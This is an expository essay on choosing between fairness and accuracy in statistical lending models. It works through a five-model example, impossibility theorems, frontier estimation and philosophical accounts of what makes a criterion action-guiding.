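# Choosing Between Fairness and Accuracy: Why Developers Lack a Criterion and How Far Ethical Theory Helps

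## Choosing among models when none is best on every count

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use statistical predictions to help make many of their decisions about people. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a judge whether a defendant will commit another crime. The prediction comes from a model, a rule that a computer program has fitted to records of past cases. A developer can usually fit many models to the same records. One may be the most accurate, while another is slightly less accurate but leads the bank to approve men and women, or black and white applicants, at more similar rates. If no model is best in both respects, the developer has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for more similar approval rates.

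The study of such disparities is called algorithmic fairness. It has developed mostly within computer science, where researchers have proposed dozens of statistics for comparing how a model's results differ between two groups, and methods for improving each statistic. There is far less agreement about why a developer should prefer one defensible model to another, which is a question of ethics as much as of statistics.

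### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, which in lending are applicants who would repay and applicants who would default. Typically the model gives each applicant a score, which estimates the probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above some threshold. Approval is the positive decision, so approving someone who defaults is a false positive, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative.

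Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. A model can score highly on it and still be useless. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a model that always predicts "no fatal road accident next year" and is right about almost everyone. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although a lender can lose the sum lent on a bad loan but only the interest by refusing a good one. The chapter's credit example assumes that a bad loan, which is a false positive, costs six times what a good loan earns. Accuracy is therefore only a rough measure of what a lender wants from a model, though it is the usual one.

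Two further figures separate the errors. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Many credit modellers call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, define a false positive as an applicant who would have repaid but is marked by the model as a defaulter, and some pages later use the same term for approved loans that went bad. From here on, a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults.

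### A lender with five models

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In group A, 6,400 people (80%) would repay, and in group B, 1,200 (60%) would. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The example assumes the lender knows whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, which real lenders do not know.

The developer has built five models, M1 to M5, which lead to the same decisions in group A and differ only in group B. In group A, the lender approves 6,200 people, of whom 5,800 repay and 400 default. The approval rate there is 77.5%, the true positive rate is 90.6% (5,800 of 6,400) and the false positive rate is 25% (400 of 1,600). Under M1, the lender approves 940 people from group B, of whom 800 repay and 140 default. Including correct refusals, the lender makes 7,000 correct decisions in group A and 1,460 in group B, so M1 has an accuracy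 of 84.6%.

Three fairness measures compare the groups:

- Demographic parity holds when the approval rates are equal. The difference between them is the approval gap. Under M1 the lender approves 47% of group B, so the gap is 30.5 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rates are equal, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Under M1 the rate in group B is 66.7%, which is 24 points below group A's.
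- Predictive equality holds when the false positive rates are equal. Under M1 the rate in group B is 17.5%, against 25% in group A.

People often want demographic parity because they think all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. They want the other two because they think that whether an applicant repays or defaults should settle their claim, and that one group should not bear more of the model's mistakes than another. All three have known weaknesses. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but picks carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Parity holds, but the carelessly chosen recruits go on to perform badly and give their group a poor record. When base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally have unequal error rates, and a lender can equalize them by making worse decisions about one group than it needs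 to.

The full set of options looks like this. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Group B approved: repay | Group B approved: default | Overall accuracy | Approval gap | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 800 | 140 | 84.6% | 30.5 | 24.0 | 7.5 |
| M2 | 940 | 300 | 84.4% | 15.5 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| M3 | 1,020 | 440 | 83.8% | 4.5 | 5.6 | 30.0 |
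| M4 | 1,050 | 500 | 83.5% | 0 | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| M5 | 900 | 340 | 83.6% | 15.5 | 15.6 | 17.5 |

One model can go at once. Under M5 the lender approves 1,240 people from group B, exactly as many as under M2, but 40 more of them default and 40 fewer repay. M2 has the same approval gap and higher accuracy, so whatever weight the lender puts on the two, it has no reason to use M5. The technical term is that M2 dominates M5: it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. (M3 happens to dominate M5 too, being more accurate with a smaller gap.)

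None of the other four models can be ruled out this way, because accuracy and the approval gap both fall at every step from M1 to M4. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving along the frontier improves one measure only by worsening another. The frontier is easy to see in this table, but finding it in real data takes some computing.

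Accuracy falls from M1 to M4 because each step approves more people who default than people who repay, and so adds more mistakes than it removes. Moving from M1 to M2 means approving 300 more people from group B, of whom 140 repay and 160 default. Moving from M2 to M3 adds 220 approvals, of whom 80 repay, and moving from M3 to M4 adds 90, of whom 30 repay.

The frontier depends on the fairness measure, however. If the lender cared about predictive equality instead of the approval gap, M1 would dominate all the other models, because it would have both the highest accuracy and the smallest disparity. M4, which has no approval gap, would come last on predictive equality, because a lender using it approves 62.5% of the people in group B who will default, against 25% in group A. That is fairly close to the textbook's careless recruiter. So someone has to choose a fairness measure before anyone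 can weigh fairness against accuracy.

### Why no useful model satisfies every measure

A natural hope is that a better model would close all the gaps together. With unequal base rates it cannot, and school arithmetic is enough to show why. Everyone the lender approves either repays or defaults, so for any group with base rate *p*

approval rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

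For group A this gives 0.8 × 90.6% + 0.2 × 25% = 77.5%, as it should. If a new model gives group B the same two rates as group A, equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold, but group B's approval rate is 0.6 × 90.6% + 0.4 × 25% = 64.4%, which is 13.1 points lower than group A's. The gap arises because a smaller share of group B's applicants are of the kind the lender mostly approves, not because the lender treats like applicants differently.

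In general, the remaining gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. It is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if the lender is as likely to approve a future defaulter as a future repayer. In the second case, the model carries no information about who will repay. For example, approving everybody would satisfy all three measures, with an accuracy of 76%.

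Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive this result and illustrate it with a hypothetical mortgage lender, where 10% of younger applicants and 33% of older ones repay on time. A lottery that picks 30% of each group passes on every measure. A useful classifier with equal error rates selects 43% of the older group and 34% of the younger. If the lender then makes the selection rates equal while keeping the true positive rates equal, the false positive rates become 10% and about 26%. Even with a perfect model, the lender in the running example would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

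The better-known impossibility theorems concern a different pair of ideas, both of which a perfect model would satisfy. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and the data supported both claims.

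Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two demands conflict. Northpointe's demand is calibration: of the people with a score of 70%, about 70% should have the outcome in question, in each group separately. ProPublica's becomes a pair of balance conditions. In lending terms, those who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should those who would default. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration forces the average score of a whole group to equal its base rate, so for the lender

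0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8 and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves *x* − *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone who repays must have a score of 1 and everyone who defaults a score of 0. So calibration and balance can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for yes-or-no decisions. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups must produce unequal error rates. The lender example shows why. In group A, 14.5 approved applicants repay for each one who defaults. If approvals in group B were equally reliable and the true positive rate were the same, the lender would approve about 1,090 applicants who would repay and only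 75 who would default. The false positive rate would then be 9.4% in group B, against 25% in group A.

The review article *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the theorem's co-authors, stresses that the same limits apply to a judge or loan officer working from intuition. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the discovery to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that they could not all hold at once. Lee and colleagues recount that this earlier research faded without producing a statistic that could settle whether a test was fair.

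How much the theorems matter in practice is debatable, since few people insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the special cases, but "close" is imprecise. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that relaxing the criteria slightly admits a large set of models that satisfy seemingly incompatible constraints. If the lender's decisions in group A are fixed, the best any model could do is split the 13.1 points, leaving all three gaps at about 6.6 points. Whether that is a slight relaxation is a matter of judgment, and achieving it would take a model that predicts much better in group B than any of the five.

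Developers cannot avoid the choice by adding tests until a model has passed enough of them to count as fair. Smola and Smola proved that if the data of two groups differ in any way, then for every finite list of criteria that a model passes there is another that it fails, even when the base rates are equal. The result is more sweeping than troubling, because any statistical difference between the groups can supply the failed criterion, including differences that no one would think unjust.

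Such conflicts occur in actual lending, and the law can add to them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a lender, found that loans to black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and that loans to men earned less than loans to women, which suggests that the lender's risk estimates were wrong for some groups. Adding race and gender to the risk model would correct the estimates but violate fair-lending law.

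### Buijsman's thesis

Suppose the lender has settled on the approval gap as its measure of fairness. It still has four models to choose from and needs a reason to pick one over the others. M1 and M4 differ by 30.5 points in the approval gap and 1.1 points in accuracy. Compared with M1, M4 gives loans to 250 more members of group B who will repay and 360 more who will not.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that developers will find little in the published literature on what counts as a good reason for choosing one model over another. Technical tools help to identify the options and structure the discussion, but they hardly help with this question. Philosophers who have taken up the problem tend to include every ethical perspective, so, in Buijsman's words, "the guidance remains vague, and difficult to use in practice for developers".

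The objection that technical methods can't choose a model for the developer is hard to dispute, as far as it goes. These methods calculate a frontier running from the most accurate model to the one with the smallest disparity, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one model on the frontier to another. The lender, for example, could use its table to eliminate M5 but not to choose among the remaining models.

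Decision trees do deliver an answer. One that Ruf and Detyniecki published in 2021 leads the user through a series of questions to a single fairness measure. Buijsman works through it for a bank. If the bank has a policy of boosting underprivileged groups and wants their share of loans to be proportional, the tree leads to demographic parity. If it has no such policy, will eventually learn who defaults, and is most concerned about false positives, the tree leads to predictive equality. In the running example, the first path leads to M4 and the second to M1, at opposite ends of the table. The result depends on the bank's answers, and the tree gives no grounds for choosing one answer over another. Ruf and Detyniecki do not dispute this; they meant to lay the choices out in order. Buijsman adds that a bank with good intentions could easily take the wrong path, since in 2018 simulations by Liu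 and colleagues, parity in lending sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off by giving its members loans they could not repay.

Buijsman's complaint that philosophical approaches are too broad is aimed chiefly at Loi and Christen's 2021 method, which scores the options on six moral principles. He grants that it covers the full spectrum of ethical views, but objects that nothing settles the scores or the weight each principle should get. He also objects that Lee and colleagues set out nine views on which inequalities are acceptable without saying what choice each would lead to. Lee and colleagues illustrate the developer's difficulty by asking whether a gain of three per cent on one fairness metric is preferable to a gain of five per cent on another. The last step of their procedure is to select the model that best fits one's values. Buijsman's own remedy is to work from a single theory,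 John Rawls's account of justice.

The thesis should be tested because the paper uses it to motivate that remedy, and at least one of the premises around it is too strong. Buijsman writes that when incomes differ, it is mathematically impossible for men and women to get loans equally often and also to default on them equally often, but a lender could arrange both. Under M1 it approves 47% of group B, and 85% of those people repay. It could also approve 47% of group A, choosing loosely enough that only 85% of them repay. This policy would be possible but foolish, because it would turn away thousands of good borrowers to no one's benefit. For any model that carries information, unequal base rates do rule out the combination of three equalities that he means the example to illustrate: equal approval rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

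The thesis also describes the literature of 2023, so it could be out of date, but later papers suggest that it still holds, at least partly. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law and lending algorithms, treats the weight of group disparities relative to performance as an unresolved issue. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that choosing a metric involves several contrasting objectives, including stakeholders' interests, people's perceptions of fairness and the law, and cites Buijsman's paper as one of the available guides. But these are passing remarks by researchers. Lenders have to choose a model whether or not researchers have published a criterion, and they may well have working rules that Buijsman's overview of published methods missed. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers asked practitioners directly whether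 they ever weigh a model's general performance against its performance across groups.

The charge that a survey of ethical theories is vague needs the closest look, because such a survey can leave a developer without an answer for two different reasons. It may stop short of working out which model each theory would favour, a gap that more work would fill. Or the theories, once worked out, may favour different models. The vagueness then accurately reflects a real disagreement, and a developer who consults only one theory gets a definite answer only by ignoring the others.

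## Finding the models worth choosing between

Buijsman limits technical methods to finding the options, which is harder than it looks from the lender's table. The table listed five existing models with exact figures. A developer who starts from a file of past loans has to produce the candidate models, can only estimate how each would perform, and may stop searching before finding a better one.

### Producing a frontier

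The developer first chooses one measure of performance and one of disparity, here accuracy and the approval gap, and then needs candidate models that differ on both. One way to get them is to repeat the training with a new random draw, for instance of the records the model learns from, which gives a slightly different model each time. Another is to add a penalty for disparity to the error that training minimises, and to raise the penalty step by step. The developer can also keep the same model and change the score that applicants in each group need for a loan.

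The developer can easily discard the dominated candidates by listing the models from most to least accurate and keeping each one only if its gap is smaller than that of every model above it. The lender's order is M1, M2, M3, M5, M4, and it discards only M5, because M5's gap is larger than M3's.

The figures in such a list should come from records not used in training, and even then they carry sampling error. M1 and M2 differ over 300 applicants in group B. M1 is right about the 160 who default and M2 about the 140 who repay. If the lender's 10,000 applicants are a sample of its future customers, this split does not establish that M1 is more accurate, since 300 tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. But there is no doubt that M2 has a much smaller gap. The evidence that M2 is more accurate than M3, and M3 more accurate than M4, is stronger. Where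 M2 and M3 differ, M2 is right about 140 applicants and M3 about 80. Where M3 and M4 differ, M3 is right about 60 and M4 about 30. Chance would rarely produce either split.

A long search introduces another bias. The model with the smallest gap out of thousands probably leads partly because of luck on the test records, so the developer should measure its gap again on new records.

A frontier traced with small models may not hold for a large one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how the frontier shifts with model size and the amount of training data. The formula is meant to help people who challenge a company's model but cannot afford to train one like it. They could fit it to as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the large one. The experiments used synthetic data, so we don't yet know how well the extrapolation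 works on a real lender's model.

### The form of the best decision rules

A frontier built from trained candidates covers only those candidates. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, worked out what the frontier looks like over every possible decision rule that uses the same information about applicants. They assume a yes-or-no decision, a yes-or-no outcome, and a rule that may treat the groups differently. They also assume that the decision maker has a payoff for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and would approve everyone who would repay and no one else if it could tell who they were. Applicants have payoffs too, and disparity is a single number that depends only on the average payoff in each group, sometimes only among those who would repay or those who would default. The three measures in the lender example fit this description, as does the payoff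 of the worst-off group.

Under these assumptions, every rule on the frontier sets one cut-off per group for the probability of repayment, without any randomness. This is easiest to see with the approval gap. Suppose that in group B the lender approves someone with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses someone with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the approval rate, and therefore the gap, unchanged, but raises the expected number of repaid loans. Any rule that allows such a swap is dominated, and only cut-off rules don't allow one. Compared with M2, M5 looks like a rule that such swaps could still improve.

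With other measures, the best rule can approve people below a cut-off instead of above it. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a default −1. Approval then harms, on average, anyone whose chance of repaying is below one half. In a simulated population with these payoffs, Wilms and Heitz found that once the gap in average payoff between groups had to fall below 0.18, the best rules approved the people in one group who were least likely to succeed and refused those most likely to. This narrows the gap by lowering that group's average payoff. Such rules can be optimal only if there is some probability of success between 0 and 1 at which approval neither helps nor harms the applicant. The approval gap has no such point, because it counts every approval as the same benefit, so its frontier contains only rules that approve people above a cut-off. Still, the example shows that being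 on the frontier is little reason to choose a model, since these harmful rules are on it because they score best on the measure someone chose.

The theorem also shows that the lender's table is incomplete. From M1 to M4 the developer lowers only group B's cut-off. On a standard set of American census records, Wilms and Heitz found that lowering one group's cut-off and raising the other's reduced the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender takes M3 and also refuses the 360 weakest of its approved applicants in group A, who have on average a 52% chance of repaying. Both groups then have an approval rate of 73%. The lender loses about 187 good loans and avoids about 173 bad ones, so accuracy falls only from 83.8% to about 83.7%. That is more accurate than M4, which also has a gap of zero but is 83.5% accurate. However, the lender would be turning away 360 people, most of whom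 would have repaid, only to make the approval rates equal. The five models remain the lender's options in what follows, but they are the best of the few considered, not of all possible models.

To apply the theorem, the developer estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, tries every pair of cut-offs on a fine grid, accepting applicants either above or below each cut-off, and discards the dominated pairs. With 1,000 values per group, a computer can quickly check all four million rules. The developer needs only the distribution of probabilities in each group to locate the frontier, but needs a good prediction for each person to reach it. On the census records, the resulting frontier lay clearly above that of an existing training algorithm. That algorithm had no access to group membership, but it still came close to using a separate cut-off for each group, through features correlated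 with membership. It is therefore doubtful that a developer can avoid group-specific rules just by withholding the group label.

The theorem covers only one disparity measure at a time, and the frontier is fixed only for the information the lender already has. A lender that learns something new about its applicants, such as their rent payments, may be able to move beyond the frontier.

### How steep the trade-off is

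The best recent evidence on how much accuracy is lost by making models fairer comes from *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), which trained about four million models on three public American datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (the census records again), whether an Alabama resident has a job, and whether a New York mortgage application led to a loan. The study compared white people with everyone else. It drew 3,000 records from each dataset, trained 5,000 models on random parts of those records, and then measured every model on the whole dataset. It repeated this 45 times for each of several methods, including logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees (the last two combine many small decision trees).

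The models differed much more in disparity than in accuracy. The largest and smallest gaps in selection rates, which for a lender are approval rates, often differed by about 20%. Accuracy varied by less than 5% across models for almost all combinations of dataset and method. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

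The 20% is the difference between extremes, however, and a developer who retrains a few times should expect a much smaller one. For eight of the nine combinations of dataset and ordinary method, the standard deviation of the gap was between one and about two percentage points. For random forests on mortgage data, it was about five. The small samples probably exaggerate the spread. Hays and colleagues point out that credit models are often trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which should make retrained models more alike.

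Limiting disparity during training did more than chance to narrow the gap in one case, the logistic regressions on mortgage data. Fairlearn, a software package that applies such a limit, reduced their average gap from 30.0 to 24.1 points and their accuracy from 73.4% to 73.3%. On the other two datasets, the gaps were already well within the limit the researchers had set, and the package changed little.

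Results like these have precedents. In 2021 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported negligible trade-offs in machine learning for public policy, and Islam, Pan and Foulds asked whether developers could make models fairer without losing accuracy. Hays and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that some disparities can be reduced with no loss of accuracy. Sceptics have doubted that the reductions amount to much, and one of them, Pace, titled an essay on the subject "Fool's Gold 2". The optimistic findings could easily lead readers to call the whole trade-off a myth.

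But a model trained for accuracy alone is seldom exactly on the frontier, and from a point inside it, accuracy and fairness can both improve. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) describes the general situation with two sets of models, those whose error is within some small margin of the lowest achievable and those that meet a given fairness requirement. Fairness noticeably reduces accuracy only if no model belongs to both sets. If the lender treats models within half a point of M1 as equally accurate, it can require a gap below 20 points without a noticeable loss of accuracy, because M2 meets both conditions. A limit of 10 points does reduce accuracy noticeably, because the most accurate model that meets it, M3, is 0.8 points less accurate than M1.

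Even on the frontier, the first reductions in the approval gap lower accuracy only slightly. The applicants closest to an accuracy-maximising cut-off have about an even chance of repaying, so approving them adds nearly as many correct decisions as mistakes. Further below the cut-off, mistakes increasingly outnumber correct decisions. For the lender, each point cut from the approval gap lowers accuracy by about 0.013 points between M1 and M2, 0.055 between M2 and M3, and 0.067 between M3 and M4. A study of only modest reductions will therefore find a negligible trade-off, while one that looks at closing the gap entirely may find a substantial trade-off in the same data.

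Better prediction can make the trade-off steeper. Even a perfect model would leave the lender with a gap of 20 points, and closing it with the least loss of accuracy would mean approving 400 people in group B who are certain to default. Accuracy would drop by four points, whereas moving from M1 to M4 reduces the gap by much more and lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. The loss would be greater because a perfect model leaves no borderline cases where the decision could be changed with little loss of accuracy.

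A developer also needs to know when to stop looking. Hays and colleagues derived a rule that works without any knowledge of how good the undiscovered models are. After *t* models, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than the best so far is at most

1 − ((*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)).

With *δ* at 5% and 100 models trained, this comes to 7.4%. Since a gap cannot shrink below zero, a lender whose best model has a gap of 10 points can expect the next one to improve on it by at most 0.74 points on average. The lender can stop if that isn't worth the cost of training. The true gains were usually far smaller. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by hundredths of a percent in every combination the researchers tried.

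When the developer has only a finite test set, the guarantee needs an extra assumption. The guarantee also did not always hold in the trials. For random forests on the employment data, the true expected gain exceeded the bound at some point in 38% of runs, when the target was 5%. The researchers attribute this to how they simulated the population, and they may be right, but a developer should treat the bound as a guide until someone has tested it under more realistic conditions. The bound also covers only repetitions of one fixed procedure, so it does not show what different data or features might achieve.

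### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

All these methods require data on who would have repaid, which a real lender has only for people it lent to. The lender can still calculate any proposed model's approval gap, since that depends only on the model's decisions. Accuracy is harder to measure, because a new model may predict repayment very well for past borrowers but badly for the kind of people the lender used to refuse.

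Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, offer two ways to test whether a better alternative nevertheless exists. They count an alternative as better if it is at least as accurate for each group, has no larger a disparity, and improves on at least one of these three measures. This standard is stricter than overall accuracy. The variant of M3 that refuses 360 more people in group A would not beat M4 by this standard, because it is less accurate for group A.

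The first method makes no assumption about why the lender approved some people and refused others. It fills in each missing outcome in the way that most favours the current model, counting people the model would refuse as defaulters and people it would approve as repayers. Liu and colleagues proved that this is the hardest case for any alternative model. If an alternative is still better for both groups, that same alternative is better whatever the missing outcomes really were, and the calculation gives the minimum accuracy each group would gain. If no alternative passes, the result is inconclusive, because the current model may look unbeatable only because the guesses favoured it. The method works for accuracy combined with the approval gap, and the researchers are still exploring whether it extends to other measures.

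The second method works with any measure but assumes more. It requires that, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval be unrelated to whether they would repay. The lender can then use approved applicants to represent similar applicants who were refused. If one in five applicants with the same features received a loan, each of those borrowers counts as five. The assumption fails when loan officers act on impressions they do not record. For example, if an officer lends only to the most convincing applicants with thin credit files, the lender's records will make that whole group look safer than it is.

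Both methods also require the lender to have approved some applicants of every kind. But a lender that strictly follows the optimal rule from the cut-off theorem approves nobody below the cut-off, so it never collects the evidence that would show whether the cut-off is in the right place. To keep testing for better alternatives, it would have to make some loans to applicants below the cut-off or rely on records from when its decisions were less consistent. The October 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues contains proofs but no applications to real data, so nobody yet knows how often the first method would give a definite answer.

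### A different frontier for each measure

The frontier so far has been based on accuracy and the approval gap. The next table adds three other measures for the same five models. Earnings cover both groups and count a repaid loan as 1 and a default as −6, following the ratio of costs in the textbook's credit example. The average payoff gives group B's applicants +1 for a repaid loan, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal.

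| Model | Accuracy | Lender's earnings | Group B false positive rate | Average payoff in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 84.6% | 3,360 | 17.5% | 0.330 |
| M2 | 84.4% | 2,540 | 37.5% | 0.320 |
| M3 | 83.8% | 1,780 | 55.0% | 0.290 |
| M4 | 83.5% | 1,450 | 62.5% | 0.275 |
| M5 | 83.6% | 2,260 | 42.5% | 0.280 |

M1 beats the other four models on predictive equality, as the first table showed, so there is no trade-off with accuracy among these five. A very small trade-off would return if the developer built more models. Group B's false positive rate is below group A's 25% under M1 and above it under M2, so a model somewhere between them would match group A exactly. Under that model, the lender would approve 60 more defaulters than under M1. If the ratio of additional repayers to additional defaulters were the same as in the full move from M1 to M2, the lender would also approve about 52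 more repayers, and accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

M1 also does best on average payoff, with the smallest gap between group B and group A's 0.675. This follows from the definitions, because when a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, each additional loan changes group B's total payoff and the number of correct decisions by the same amount. If defaults do less harm, the order can change. Moving from M1 to M2 adds 140 repaid loans and 160 defaults, so group B gains if a default does less than seven-eighths as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The last step, to M4, adds 30 repaid loans and 60 defaults, so it helps the group only if the harm is less than half the good.

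The choice of performance measure matters just as much. M4 is only 1.1 points less accurate than M1, but it earns the lender 57% less. Reports of negligible trade-offs mostly concern accuracy or similar measures, so a lender with costs like these has reason to ask about earnings before relying on them.

A developer who can't decide between disparity measures might use several at once. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that adjusts an existing model's scores separately for each group, so that demographic parity, equal error rates and equal reliability of scores all hold to within small margins that the user sets. In its experiments, disparities fell on all these measures at once, with little loss of performance. But using more measures makes it harder to eliminate models. Apart from exact ties, a model that can't be eliminated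 on two measures can't be eliminated on three, since another model would also have to match it on the third. If the lender counts both the approval gap and the gap in false positive rates, M1 to M4 all remain.

### From metrics to values

The frontier describes a conflict between two measures, a model's accuracy and its disparity. Fazelpour objects that philosophers, policymakers and computer scientists routinely read it as a conflict between values, as if lower accuracy always meant worse decisions and lower disparity always meant more justice. He gives three reasons why these assumptions can be wrong.

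The first argument concerns what the numbers measure. An American health programme used medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients' spending was an especially poor guide to their need, so a model that predicted spending accurately underestimated that need. Correcting the target would have improved both accuracy and fairness. The lender could have a milder version of this problem. If 11 of the 160 defaults between M1 and M2 were recording errors, M2 would be the more accurate model as well as the one with the smaller gap. M4 would need a larger share of errors, with more than 15 of the 60 additional defaults between M3 and M4 recorded wrongly, before it became more accurate than M3. Repayment is also a better-defined target than medical need. If the records are sound and the groups really do repay at different rates, this argument does not remove the lender's trade-off between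 accuracy and fairness.

When people work with a model, the most accurate model may not make the most accurate team. The March 2024 preprint of *Disciplining deliberation* shows this with an example involving two equally common kinds of case. One algorithm has an error of 0.50 on both kinds. A second has an error of 0.45 on the first kind and 0.65 on the second, so it is worse overall. A human expert has errors of 0.75 and 0.45. If each case goes to whichever partner handles that kind better, the team's error is 0.45 with the weaker algorithm and 0.475 with the stronger one. The example assumes that someone knows in advance who is better at which kind of case, and it includes no fairness measure. It is relevant to a lender whose loan officers review the model's advice, but hardly relevant to one that has automated the decision.

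Fazelpour's third reason is that effects change over time. Research on workplace teams suggests that moving towards demographic parity can hurt the performance of a very homogeneous team but improve that of a team that is already somewhat diverse, so an early loss may turn into a lasting gain. In lending he expects the opposite danger, that an early gain turns into a later loss, because defaults also damage borrowers' credit records. Buijsman used simulations of this danger against the decision tree. If it occurred, a lender that moved from M1 to M4 would give up accuracy and might also harm the people it meant to help.

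These arguments give good reason not to read values straight off a chart, but they do not show that the conflict is unreal. Each replaces one pair of measures with a better pair, using true need instead of spending, the team's errors instead of the model's, or effects over ten years instead of effects today. Unless one option is best on both new measures, the options form a new frontier. Fazelpour accepts this and says that the wider view often exposes new tensions. He does establish that the lender should check its records, its officers' role and what later happens to its borrowers before it worries about a point of accuracy.

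After that work, M5 is still ruled out because M2 matches or beats it on every measure considered here. A lender that gives the approval gap any weight still has to choose among M1 to M4.

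## What a criterion must do to guide the choice

The lender needs a criterion that its developer can use to choose among M1 to M4. Philosophers call a principle action-guiding if a person can work out from it what to do in a given case, using information and abilities that the person has or can get. They developed this idea for morality and politics, and it helps to separate faults in a criterion from faults in how people apply it.

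### Following a principle

A person can conform to a principle without being guided by it. Smith (2012), in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, gives the example of a diner who orders fish instead of pork and so conforms to the dietary law in Leviticus. If the diner has never heard of that law, or knows it but only wants to avoid cholesterol, the law did not guide the order. A principle guides people only if they choose an act because they want to conform to the principle and believe the act does so. By this standard, a lender that installs M2 because it is the cheapest to run is not guided by a fairness rule, even if following the rule would also have led it to install M2.

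People can also try to follow a principle and get it wrong. Smith describes a man whose principle is to give his wife a card on their wedding anniversary and only then, but who has the date wrong by a week. He derives a clear instruction from his principle and acts on it, though the principle did not require a card that day. Smith calls this the ability to use a principle in the narrow sense. The broad sense also requires that the person can perform the act and that the act conforms to the principle. Suppose the lender's rule is to use the most accurate model with an approval gap below 10 points, which is M3. If faulty test records put M2's gap at 9 points, the lender will install M2 and, like the husband, will have used its rule only in the narrow sense.

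The philosopher Eugene Bales raised another difficulty. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Someone with no idea what their acts will lead to can still derive the instruction "Perform the act that would maximize utility", but it is no help because they can't tell which act that is. Smith therefore requires the person to believe, of a particular act, that they can perform it and that it has the feature the principle specifies. Lee and colleagues' last step, selecting the model that best fits one's values, fails this test unless the developer already knows which model that is.

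In *Principles as Guides*, North (2016) sets out what a principle of justice must do before citizens can use it to make decisions. It must recommend a coherent course of action. It must give consistent verdicts, treating like cases alike, and if a theory contains several principles, they must not conflict. (Rawls rejected intuitionism, which offers several principles without ranking them, as "but half a conception of justice".) Its verdicts must also be determinate. North argues that the principle that institutions should treat everyone with equal respect fails here, because people can present almost any policy as consistent with it unless someone explains what respect involves. Finally, the principle must cover a reasonable range of cases.

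The person applying the principle has to meet conditions too. They must know that it applies to them, understand it, hold correct beliefs about the relevant facts, and be able to do what it prescribes. North does not excuse people who fail to meet these conditions when they easily could have. A voter who never looks at the parties' policies can't complain that a principle about voting gave no guidance. But North would not expect the same voter to give up a career for politics. Similarly, we can expect a lender to measure its approval gap on new records, but not to foresee every borrower's finances ten years from now.

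North also distinguishes being unable to follow a principle from being unwilling to. North mainly argues that justice can usually guide people even while others ignore its demands, because a person who refuses to comply could still have used the principle. So a bank that ignores a clear fairness rule to protect its profits does not lack a criterion.

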